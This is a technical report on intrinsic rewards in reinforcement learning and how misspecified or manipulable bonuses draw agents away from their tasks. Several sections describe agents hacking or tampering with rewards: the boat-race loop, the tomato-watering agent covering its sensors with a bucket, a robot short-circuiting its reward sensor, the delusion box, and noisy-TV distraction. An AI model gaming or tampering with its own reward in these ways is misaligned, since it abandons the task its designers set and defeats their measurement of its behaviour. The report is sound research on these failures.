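# Robustness of reinforcement learning agents to misspecified or manipulable intrinsic rewards

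## Intrinsic rewards and the algorithms that learn from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each step the agent receives a state s, a description of its current situation, and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the reward r. The agent's policy π is the rule that maps each state to either one action or a probability for every available action. In Atari video games, long a standard test, the state is a short run of recent screens, the actions are joystick moves and button presses, and the reward is the change in the score.

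An agent that looked only at the next reward would never give up a small gain now for a larger one later. Learning algorithms therefore work with the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step onwards, in which later rewards count for less. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard form

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where the discount γ is usually a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its size; with γ = 0.999 it counts for about 90 per cent. The value of a state, V(s), is the return that an agent can expect from that state if it follows a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better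 an action is than the policy's average choice in that state.

### Why designers add a second reward

The extrinsic reward is the reward for the task itself, supplied by the environment or the designer. In many tasks it is sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step. One navigation task built on the video game *Doom* has nine rooms joined by corridors and gives a single point when the agent finds a vest. Even a perfect route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. An agent that starts out acting at random will rarely find the vest, and until it does, it receives no reward that could distinguish a good action from a bad one.

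The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent's own system computes and which pays for something like novelty or surprise. Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, write the sum as

r = rₑ + βrᵢ

where rₑ is the extrinsic reward, rᵢ the intrinsic reward, and β the intrinsic coefficient, which sets the weight of the second term. The agent learns from the total and has no separate knowledge of which part the designer cares about.

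The gain from an intrinsic reward can be large. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards, and a random agent leaves the first room only once every few million steps. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on the game score alone and another on the score plus a novelty bonus. At the end of training, the first averaged 2,497 points and the second 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

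Choosing β is mostly trial and error. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, tuned it by hand for five small grid-world tasks, and the values they chose for the same curiosity reward ranged from 0.000001 to 0.1 across the tasks. A weight that helps in one maze may therefore be far too large in another, and the designer cannot tell this from the formula.

### Three intrinsic rewards

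The simplest novelty bonus counts visits. Let N(s) be the number of times the agent has reached state s during training; the bonus for reaching it again is

rᵢ = 1/√N(s)

The first visit to a state earns a reward of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1, so the agent gains by moving to states it has visited less. Some designers use 1/N(s), which falls faster. Counting works in a small grid but fails when the state is an image, because almost every image differs from all earlier ones by at least a pixel, so nearly every count stays at one. Kayal and colleagues use a hash function that maps each image to a short code, which similar images tend to share, and count the codes instead.

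A second family of bonuses rewards prediction error. The system trains a model to predict what will happen next and rewards the agent where the model predicts badly, on the assumption that large errors indicate unfamiliar states. Predicting raw pixels would be a poor way to do this. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching the leaves, even though they are irrelevant to anything it does. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) tries to filter out such distractions in three steps.

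1. An encoder network φ turns each state into a short list of numbers, its features. The encoder learns together with an inverse model, which receives the features of two successive states, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), and has to guess which action led from one to the other. Training thus favours features that help to identify the agent's actions, and gives no incentive to encode the leaves.
2. A forward model receives φ(sₜ) and the action aₜ and predicts the features of the next state. Call this prediction p.
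3. The intrinsic reward is the squared error of that prediction, rᵢ = (η/2)‖p − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖², where η is a scaling factor.

As the agent revisits a situation, its forward model predicts that situation better, so the intrinsic reward shrinks. The design relies on the assumption that anything that stays unpredictable is also irrelevant to the agent's actions. That assumption fails when the agent's own actions have random results, which is one way curiosity rewards draw agents away from the task.

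Random Network Distillation (RND), the bonus behind the *Montezuma's Revenge* result, avoids predicting the future altogether. Burda and colleagues start with a neural network f whose weights they set at random and never change. It turns each observation into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular. A second network, g, trains on the agent's experience to reproduce the output of the first. The reward for arriving at a state is the remaining mismatch:

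rᵢ = ‖g(sₜ₊₁) − f(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The reward is small on observations like those g has trained on, where its output closely matches f's, and large on unfamiliar ones, where the mismatch is large. Since f always gives the same output for the same input, the agent can't earn reward from randomness in the target. To test whether the error falls as inputs become more familiar, Burda and colleagues trained g on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The more examples of the other digit g trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit.

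Like the count bonus, the RND bonus falls as the agent revisits a state. The count bonus always halves by the fourth visit, but how fast the RND bonus falls depends on how quickly the second network learns. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) criticizes RND for this. The raw RND bonus also varies in size between games and during training, so Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the spread of intrinsic returns before using it.

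Unlike an ordinary game score, these bonuses change while the agent learns. A room that yields a large bonus early in training may yield almost none later. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) treats the relation between how fast such a reward changes and how stable the learner remains as an unresolved problem. These changes are also a first reason to examine the learning algorithm, since algorithms differ in how long they keep old experience.

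### How an algorithm turns reward into behaviour

**Learning values.** Q-learning estimates Q(s, a) for every state and action and then prefers the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves the estimate for the action just taken a little way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

that is, the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. Always taking the best-looking action would leave the others untried, so the agent usually follows an ε-greedy rule: with probability ε it acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. It stores the last million frames of experience in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. In their Atari experiments ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and then stayed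 there. The maximum in the formula has a known cost. Where estimates are noisy, it tends to pick out those that are too high, and *Learning to Play* (2026) lists the resulting overestimation among the problems of Q-learning.

Sarsa differs from Q-learning in one term. Its target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning therefore estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step on, while Sarsa estimates the value of the agent's actual behavior, including its random actions. In a textbook grid world, the shortest path to the goal runs along the edge of a cliff, and the agent loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall. Q-learning settles on this path and occasionally falls during training because of its random moves. Given the same rewards, Sarsa settles on a longer path farther from the edge because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning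 For Economics* (2026) explains, its values account for the chance that exploration ends in a fall. If the exploration rate ε shrinks to zero over training, both algorithms arrive at the shortest path.

This contrast is the standard illustration of on-policy and off-policy learning. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns about the same policy that collects its data. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, learns about one policy (the target policy) from data collected by another (the behaviour policy). Off-policy algorithms can reuse old experience many times, so they need less data, though *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes them as more complex and often less stable. When the reward is intrinsic, a stored transition may also carry a novelty bonus from when the place was still new. Unless the system recomputes the bonus, the algorithm keeps learning from a reward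 that the agent could no longer get.

**Adjusting the policy directly.** Policy-gradient algorithms train a neural network that outputs action probabilities, without needing to rank actions by value. They try actions and raise the probabilities of those that turned out well. The oldest of these algorithms, REINFORCE, weights each change by the return that followed the action. Returns are noisy, and if they are all positive, every action the agent tries is pushed towards a higher probability, so only the relative sizes of the pushes distinguish better actions from worse ones. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) reduces the noise by adding a critic, which predicts V(s). The policy (the actor) then learns from the advantage, so an action gains probability only if it did better than the critic predicted. Pathak and colleagues trained their curious agents with A3C, a version of this method that runs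 many copies of the agent in parallel without making them wait for one another.

Plain policy gradients have a practical weakness: several updates on the same batch of experience can push the policy so far that performance collapses. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, addresses this through the probability ratio

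ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. For each sampled action with estimated advantage A, PPO maximises the smaller of two quantities, ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A. The second uses the ratio after cutting it to a fixed range. This ε has nothing to do with random exploration; Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2.

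Suppose the old policy chose an action 10 per cent of the time and the action turned out better than expected. PPO's clipped objective rises as the new policy raises that probability to 12 per cent, then stays flat. Had the action turned out worse than expected, the objective would stop rising once the probability fell to 8 per cent. Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further in one update, but it does not strictly limit how far the policy moves. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it. PPO is on-policy and has become a common default in games, robotics and, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the training of language models.

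Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) combines a policy network with off-policy learning from a replay memory, and it changes what the agent maximises. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, add to every reward a bonus for the randomness of the policy:

maximise the expected sum of r + αH(π(·|s))

Here H is the entropy of the policy in state s, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and highest if it takes all actions equally often. The temperature α sets the weight of the entropy term, and as α approaches zero, the objective reduces to the ordinary one. PPO and A2C often include an entropy term too, but only to regularize each update. In SAC, entropy is part of the value estimates, so a state has a higher value if the agent can act more randomly later on. Kayal and colleagues even class policy entropy as an intrinsic reward, and the two are indeed similar, since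 both are bonuses generated within the agent's system.

In discussions of whether some algorithms are more robust to bad rewards than others, "optimiser" means the whole learning algorithm, from the incoming reward to the finished policy. In deep learning, the word also means the gradient method that adjusts a network's weights, such as Adam. In the RND experiments, PPO is the optimiser in the first sense, and Adam is a component of it.

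### Three things called clipping

Reward clipping changes the reward before the agent learns from it. Scores differ widely between Atari games, so Mnih and colleagues turned every positive reward into 1 and every negative reward into −1 during training. This let them use the same learning rate for all games. They acknowledged that the agent then cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones. Later versions of DQN clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1, which leaves rewards already in that range unchanged.

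PPO clips the probability ratio ρ, not the reward, so a very large reward still produces a very large advantage. Within one update, the clipping limits how far the policy can move in response and still improve the objective.

Gradient clipping works at an even lower level. Before each update to the network's weights, the system computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the proposed change, and shortens it if it exceeds a set length. This limits how much a single unusual batch can change the weights, but it does not directly constrain rewards or action probabilities.

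One training run can clip any combination of rewards, gradients and probability ratios. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues list a PPO clipping factor of 0.2 and a gradient clipping value of 0.5 as separate settings. In their RND setup, Burda and colleagues clipped the extrinsic reward to between −1 and 1 and the probability ratio to between 0.9 and 1.1, but left the intrinsic reward unclipped. Readers therefore learn little about an agent's exposure to a bad intrinsic reward from a statement that it "uses clipping".

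### The question

Burda and colleagues point out that an exploration bonus works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, since the designer only has to change the reward. A designer can also keep the reward and change the algorithm. This choice may matter when the intrinsic reward is faulty, either because it rewards the wrong behaviour or because the agent can increase it without achieving anything. All the algorithms described above train the agent to increase its total reward, even when that reward is faulty. But they explore differently, forget at different speeds and change their policies by different amounts, and in the cliff example, two of them learned different behaviour from the same reward.

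## What makes an intrinsic reward misspecified or manipulable

The standard for judging a reward is the true reward, which would score behaviour as the designer intends, whether or not anyone can compute it. A reward is misspecified if maximising it does not produce the behaviour the designer wants. It is manipulable if the agent or an outsider can raise it by acting on its source or inputs, without the agent achieving what the reward is meant to measure. Either fault can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent earns more of the specified reward but less of the true reward.

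Every intrinsic reward makes the agent's total reward differ from the task reward, but this difference alone is not a fault. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) suggests that a designer may want to change which policy is optimal. Its method adjusts the intrinsic reward during training so that the resulting policy earns more extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward should be judged by the behaviour it produces. An exploration bonus is meant to make the agent discover things it did not know, so the bonus is sound if the agent can raise it only by discovering them.

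### Two gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small grid environments for testing agents. Each environment has a reward function, which the agent learns from, and a performance function, which serves as the true reward and is never shown to the agent. The rewards are task rewards, but a reward computed by the agent's own system can also be misspecified or manipulable.

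In the boat race, the agent should sail clockwise around a track for 100 steps. It receives 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and the performance function measures its net clockwise progress. An agent that repeatedly steps backwards off an arrow tile and then forwards onto it again collects 3 points every second step, up to 150 in an episode, but makes no net progress. Sailing laps would earn it no more. This reward is misspecified because the formula rewards the wrong behavior, even though the sensors work and the sum is correct. A better formula, such as one that subtracts 3 points for each backward step off an arrow tile, would fix this.

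In the tomato environment, the agent waters plants by walking onto their tiles, and each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered. One cell contains a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every plant looks watered. An agent that stays in this cell gets the maximum reward at every step while the plants dry out. The formula, one point per watered plant, matches the designer's wishes, but the reward is manipulable because the agent controls the information that goes into it. The two algorithms that Leike and colleagues trained had no mechanism for handling either loophole.

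The two faults tend to need different fixes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, which a more accurate reward could in principle prevent, from reward tampering, which may require better protection of the hardware, software and data behind the reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) separates interference with the reward function itself from interference with its inputs. The bucket is an example of input tampering. Another is an agent that earns reward for each diamond it appears to have collected and feeds itself fake observations of diamonds.

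The boundary is not sharp. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) points out that a reward function could forbid all tampering if the state recorded the tampering's effects. A designer who foresaw the bucket could penalise that cell. The boundary is even harder to draw for intrinsic rewards, because their inputs are the agent's own observations, which almost every action changes. Walking into an unexplored room raises a novelty bonus as intended, but switching on a screen of random images may raise it just as much, even though the agent can learn nothing from them.

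### A sound bonus with too much weight

An agent can also neglect its task when its bonus works as intended. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small map that has task rewards at the top and an empty corridor along the bottom. At the start of training, every location is new and gives a bonus, so the agent can increase its total reward by moving along the corridor, away from task rewards that it could easily have found. The bonus correctly reflects that the corridor is unexplored, but the coefficient β gives novelty too much weight relative to the task.

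Chen and colleagues found that the RND bonus, which helps so much in *Montezuma's Revenge*, lowered PPO's score in *James Bond*, another Atari game. The blog post *Goal Hijacking* describes the extreme case, in which the world is so large that the agent can always find something new and never has to finish its task. The post calls this hijacking to distinguish it from the exploitation of a flawed reward. In this report's terms, the sum of the bonus and the task reward is misspecified, even though the bonus itself is sound.

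Lowering the bonus coefficient β is the obvious way to reduce distraction. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes how designers also lower it when a bonus is faulty, until the problematic behaviour disappears. The fault remains, but the agent gives up less reward by ignoring it. A smaller β also makes the bonus less helpful where task rewards are sparse.

### The noisy TV in numbers

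The noisy TV is a source of endless unpredictable observations that keeps a curiosity reward high and teaches nothing. Suppose an agent stands in front of such a screen, 20 steps from a goal worth 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the walk there pays no bonus. With a discount of 0.99, the value of leaving at once is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If the screen pays an intrinsic reward of 0.5 at every step, weighted by β, the value of watching for ever is

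0.5β(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.5β / (1 − 0.99) = 50β

Watching therefore has the higher value once β exceeds about 0.016. The value of watching for a while and then leaving is a weighted average of the two values above, so the best policy is either to leave immediately or never to leave.

The threshold for β depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, the goal is worth 0.98 and the screen 500β, so a β of 0.002 is enough to keep the agent at the screen. Looking further ahead makes the trap worse in this case, because a small reward that never stops adds up to more. The threshold also rises in proportion to the goal reward. With the earlier discount factor and a goal reward of 10, the agent would prefer the goal up to a β of about 0.16.

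If the bonus fades, the agent begins to watch at the same coefficient as before but eventually leaves. Each further step of watching delays the goal and so loses the agent 1 per cent of 0.82, or about 0.008. The agent does better by staying only while the weighted bonus is larger than that. Suppose the bonus starts at 0.5β and falls by 10 per cent with each step. The best policy is then to watch for 18 steps before walking to the goal if β = 0.1, and for 40 steps if β = 1. If the bonus instead falls like the count bonus, to 0.5β/√n on the nth step, the agent should watch for 37 steps and 3,737 steps respectively. When the bonus fades slowly, the wait can still be longer than a whole episode.

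Whether a bonus fades as the agent watches a noisy screen depends on what the bonus measures. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which more experience can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it cannot. Prediction error includes both, so a bonus based on it does not fade completely. A count bonus that treats each new image as a new state does not fade either. Such bonuses are misspecified because they reward unpredictability when the designer wanted to reward learning. If the agent can switch the screen on, they are also manipulable.

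### Rewards that cannot be hacked

One might hope for a reward that is imperfect but safe to maximise. Skalse and colleagues make this idea exact. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions, one of them the true reward and the other a proxy, the reward the agent trains on. The pair is hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

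J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if a policy change that increases the proxy return never decreases the true return. Two kinds of unhackable pair are of little interest. In the first, one of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return, so it cannot conflict with the other reward. In the second, the two rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, so any differences between them do not affect which policies are better.

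Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the proxy and true rewards form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. If it is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen's value can never outweigh a difference in the other two rooms.

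The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, while another cleans only the attic half the time and nothing the other half. The owner values the first at 1 and the second at 0.5, but the proxy gives them rewards of 0 and 0.5, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if they are equivalent. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy visits it. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in the space of visit counts along which return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that gives every action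 some probability can always be changed in this way.

The theorem holds for any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning one in which all the action probabilities can vary a little. It therefore still applies when the set is restricted to policies whose return is close to the best possible, or to policies that are nearly deterministic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same result from a broader theorem, which also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

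Finite sets of policies are the exception, including the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment. For any reward function and almost any such set, there is a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the reward function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original proof used without stating: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that some such proxy exists, and a designer's novelty bonus may not produce one.

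For an intrinsic reward, the two rewards to compare are the extrinsic reward rₑ and the sum rₑ + βrᵢ. If the extrinsic reward is the true one, the theorem implies that this pair is hackable for every β above zero, unless the sum is trivial or the bonus leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, which potential-based shaping is designed to do. The possible damage shrinks as β does. If one policy has a higher total return than another, its extrinsic return can be lower by at most β times the intrinsic return it gains, which is 50β for the screen above. With β = 0.001, the agent would never give up more than 0.05 in expected extrinsic return for the screen.

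Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they disagree only on policies that training would never reach. Laidlaw and colleagues give a looser definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward, and hacking occurs when the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues assumes a finite environment and a fixed reward for each state and action, so it applies to a fading bonus only if the bonus is treated as frozen at one moment.

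### When the agent cannot tell which rewards are false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, ask whether an agent could do well by the true reward even though it observes only a faulty one. In their corrupt reward model, each state s has a true reward, and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

R_observed(s) = C(s, R_true(s))

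"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" uses a function C to map the true reward in each state to the reward the agent observes. Where the reward is sound, C leaves it unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. In that state, C maps every true reward to 1, the maximum. The model covers both misspecified and manipulable rewards because it represents where the observed reward is wrong but not why.

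They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy for the same environment. Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and that the agent cannot rule out any true reward function or corruption function. Under these assumptions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

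The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and a different corruption function produces exactly the same observations. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects 80 units of true reward over 100 steps in one, it collects 20 in the other. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes, but its observations are equally consistent with the cake reward being the false one.

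The theorem covers every policy, so it applies to every learning algorithm, whatever its exploration, clipping or update size. But its assumptions are extreme. Everitt and colleagues do not find the result surprising, because an observed reward that may be corrupt in any way carries no information about the true reward.

Everitt and colleagues therefore consider much milder conditions, in which some states are certainly safe, only a limited number of the others are corrupt, the agent can reach and remain in any state, and high true rewards are common. Even then, an ordinary reward-maximising agent loses nearly as much as possible in some cases they construct. With ten risky states, its average loss is 0.9 per step out of a maximum of 1. An agent that knows about corruption and tries to maximise the expected true reward can do just as badly, because it has no way to learn which states are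 corrupt. They get better results by giving the agent other sources of information about rewards or, under some assumptions, by making its choice among good options partly random.

With intrinsic rewards, the designer often knows which part of the reward to trust. If the extrinsic reward is reliable, only the intrinsic bonus is in doubt, which rules out most of the corruption functions that the no-free-lunch theorem allows. An agent that learns only from the sum of the two rewards cannot use this knowledge.

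### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, use a thought experiment to examine an extreme case of manipulation. They imagine a delusion box, a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to replace its observations with any others, and ask what four ideal agents would do with it. These agents weigh all computable hypotheses about their environment, which no real machine could do, so their choices depend only on what they maximise, not on any weakness in learning.

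The reward-seeking agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it enters the box by the time its confidence that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), which is about 67 per cent for r̄ = 0.5.

The goal-seeking agent receives a single reward when its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the reward. It enters the box if that would produce the matching observations sooner than doing the real work.

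The prediction-seeking agent receives a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show a simple sequence, which is easier to predict than the world.

**The knowledge-seeking agent** gets more reward as it rules out more hypotheses about its environment. The agent writes the program that produces the delusion box's output, so it learns nothing about the outside world from that output. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not use the box consistently.

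An intrinsic reward for confidence or low prediction error resembles the prediction-seeker's, and an agent can raise it by making its surroundings more predictable. Curiosity and novelty bonuses are closer to knowledge-seeking. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains the difference by saying that manipulation can fake rewards but not knowledge.

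*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the knowledge-seeker escapes the box only if the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box that could do so would be a noisy TV. The 2011 knowledge-seeker chooses actions that make its observations as unpredictable as possible. This works in a world without chance, where anything unpredictable is something the agent has yet to learn, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that noise distracts such an agent in a world with chance.

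Orseau and colleagues (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fix this by rewarding changes in the agent's beliefs instead of surprise, and prove that their agent does not treat noise as information. For example, if an agent already knows that a coin is fair, each toss still carries one bit of surprise, so an agent that seeks surprise could watch the tosses forever. The tosses do not change its beliefs, so its information gain is zero. If the agent instead thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, the first toss has an expected information gain of about 0.31 bits, and the expected gain shrinks as the agent becomes more certain which coin it is.

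This fixes the definition of the bonus, but a practical system has to estimate information gain with a learned model, and the model's errors may make the bonus reward noise again. Even a perfect information bonus could distract the agent from its task if β is too large, and it would not protect the extrinsic reward from a delusion box.

### Incentives present, revealed and pursued

Trained agents often miss loopholes that would increase their reward, though an ideal agent would find them all. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, define terms for the steps between a loophole existing and an agent exploiting it. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would increase the learner's reward or other measure of performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough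 capacity and training; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way.

Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. If some kinds of user are easier to predict than others, the system has an incentive to drive the difficult ones away. An algorithm that doesn't account for how its recommendations affect the future audience will not learn to do this, so the incentive stays hidden. Changing the training procedure can reveal it even if the scoring stays the same, as Krueger and colleagues showed in experiments. Even then, the system may not act on the incentive, because the behaviour is too hard to learn or another strategy scores higher.

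In the noisy-TV example with β = 0.1, the incentive to watch is present. An agent with a discount factor of zero learns only from immediate reward, so it gets no credit for walking towards a screen several steps away, and the incentive to seek out the screen is hidden from it. If the agent is already in front of the screen, it gets the bonus immediately and learns to stay. The same algorithm can therefore hide an incentive in one part of an environment and reveal it in another.

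The terms also limit what a successful test can prove. An agent that never puts on the bucket may have an algorithm that hides the incentive, or it may not have found the bucket yet. Krueger and colleagues warn that limited capacity, too little training and chance can look like a hidden incentive, and they use very simple environments to reduce this ambiguity.

Reward clipping and entropy regularisation change the quantity that the agent maximises, so they can change which behaviours score well during training. A limit on the size of policy updates does not change that quantity, so it can affect only whether and how soon the agent learns a given behaviour.

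## Curiosity and novelty rewards that draw agents away from the task

An incentive can exist without agents pursuing it, so training runs are needed to measure how far a bonus draws agents away from the task. Most of the published experiments use PPO and vary the bonus or the environment, but one large comparison uses an algorithm derived from DQN.

### A maze with a television

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained PPO agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with the prediction error of a forward model as the only reward. They used the game score only to measure performance. They also hid the end of each episode from the agents, because that signal can reveal the task. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent that only tries to stay alive scores well.

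When the forward model used features from an inverse model, as in ICM, the curious agent outscored a random player in 75 per cent of the Atari games. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to place new scenery and points along the same route, so a curious agent finds both. In some games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent did worse than random play. These scores indicate how well curiosity matches a task, but they give little evidence about whether it would outweigh a task reward, since the agents had none.

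Another experiment in the same study combined the two rewards. Its maze had nine rooms, and the agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal in the room farthest from its start. PPO never found the goal when this was its only reward. With a curiosity bonus, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. Learning slowed drastically when the maze also contained a television and the agent had an extra action that switched it to a random channel, though in some runs the agent still learned to reach the goal reliably after long training.

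ICM's filter did not solve the problem, because a new picture on the screen helps to identify the agent's last action as changing the channel. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) calls this action-triggered noise and distinguishes it from state noise, such as a screen that flickers whatever the agent does.

### Doorways and skulls

Burda and colleagues built the television because they had not seen random noise attract agents in their games. They did see this in *Montezuma's Revenge* in their later work on RND, where they compared two PPO agents that differed only in the prediction problem behind the bonus. One agent had the usual RND bonus. The other agent's network predicted the fixed network's output one step ahead, from the current observation and the agent's action, which made the bonus a forward-model error like ICM's. This second agent finished with an average of 400 points,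 compared with 8,152 for the RND agent and 2,497 for PPO without a bonus.

The forward-model agent ended up walking back and forth between two rooms. In this version of the game, the emulator sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it chose, a common way to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. At the edge of a room, it is impossible to predict whether one more step will take the agent through the door, so the prediction error never goes away and the agent keeps earning reward from it.

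Similar behaviour appeared in *Private Eye*, where the forward-model agent scored 33 points against 105 for plain PPO. In *Venture*, however, the same bonus raised PPO's average score from 0 to 1,712, so a designer who tested it only on that game would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

Once the RND agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it kept returning to dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which would keep the bonus high.

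The way returns were computed may have contributed to this behaviour. The extrinsic return stops when the game is over, while the intrinsic return carries on into the next game. When the agent dies, it therefore loses the points it still expected to earn, which were few by this stage. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues cite the behaviour as a case of reward hacking. The evidence that it did harm is weak, because it comes from watching the agent play, with no count of how often the agent danced or what it lost by doing so, and this agent also had the highest score.

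Raising the intrinsic discount factor, which makes the agent look further ahead for novelty, from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the agent's score when the extrinsic discount factor was also 0.999. This fits the noisy-TV calculation, in which a higher discount factor made a lasting bonus harder to leave. But the same change had helped agents trained on novelty alone find more rooms, and the experiment does not show why the two results differ.

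### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that do not

More practice would eventually make the skull less rewarding, but no amount of practice would do this for the doorway. Burda and colleagues explain the difference by listing four reasons why a prediction can fail:

1. The network has trained on too few similar examples.
2. The correct answer is partly random.
3. The network lacks the information or the capacity to produce the correct answer.
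4. Training fails to find the best version of the network.

An exploration bonus is supposed to measure prediction error caused by too little training data, which shrinks as the agent gains experience. At the doorway, the error comes from randomness, so it persists. RND is designed to avoid errors caused by randomness or by a model too limited to fit its target, since its target is deterministic and the trained network can copy it. Any such bonus can still stay above zero if training fails to find the best fit.

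A fading bonus can lead an agent to a reward, but the agent needs extrinsic reward to keep collecting it. Agents trained on RND alone, with no extrinsic reward, scored points in *Montezuma's Revenge* because keys and doors lead to new rooms. In the best setting, four of five runs reached a return of 6,700 at some point. The agents did not keep scoring at that level because familiar routes no longer gave them a bonus.

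The bonus may also fade too late to help. Hou and colleagues argue that bonuses built to separate learnable from unlearnable uncertainty eventually stop drawing agents to a noisy TV, but need so much data that noise dominates early exploration. An agent with a limited training budget could spend most of it watching the TV.

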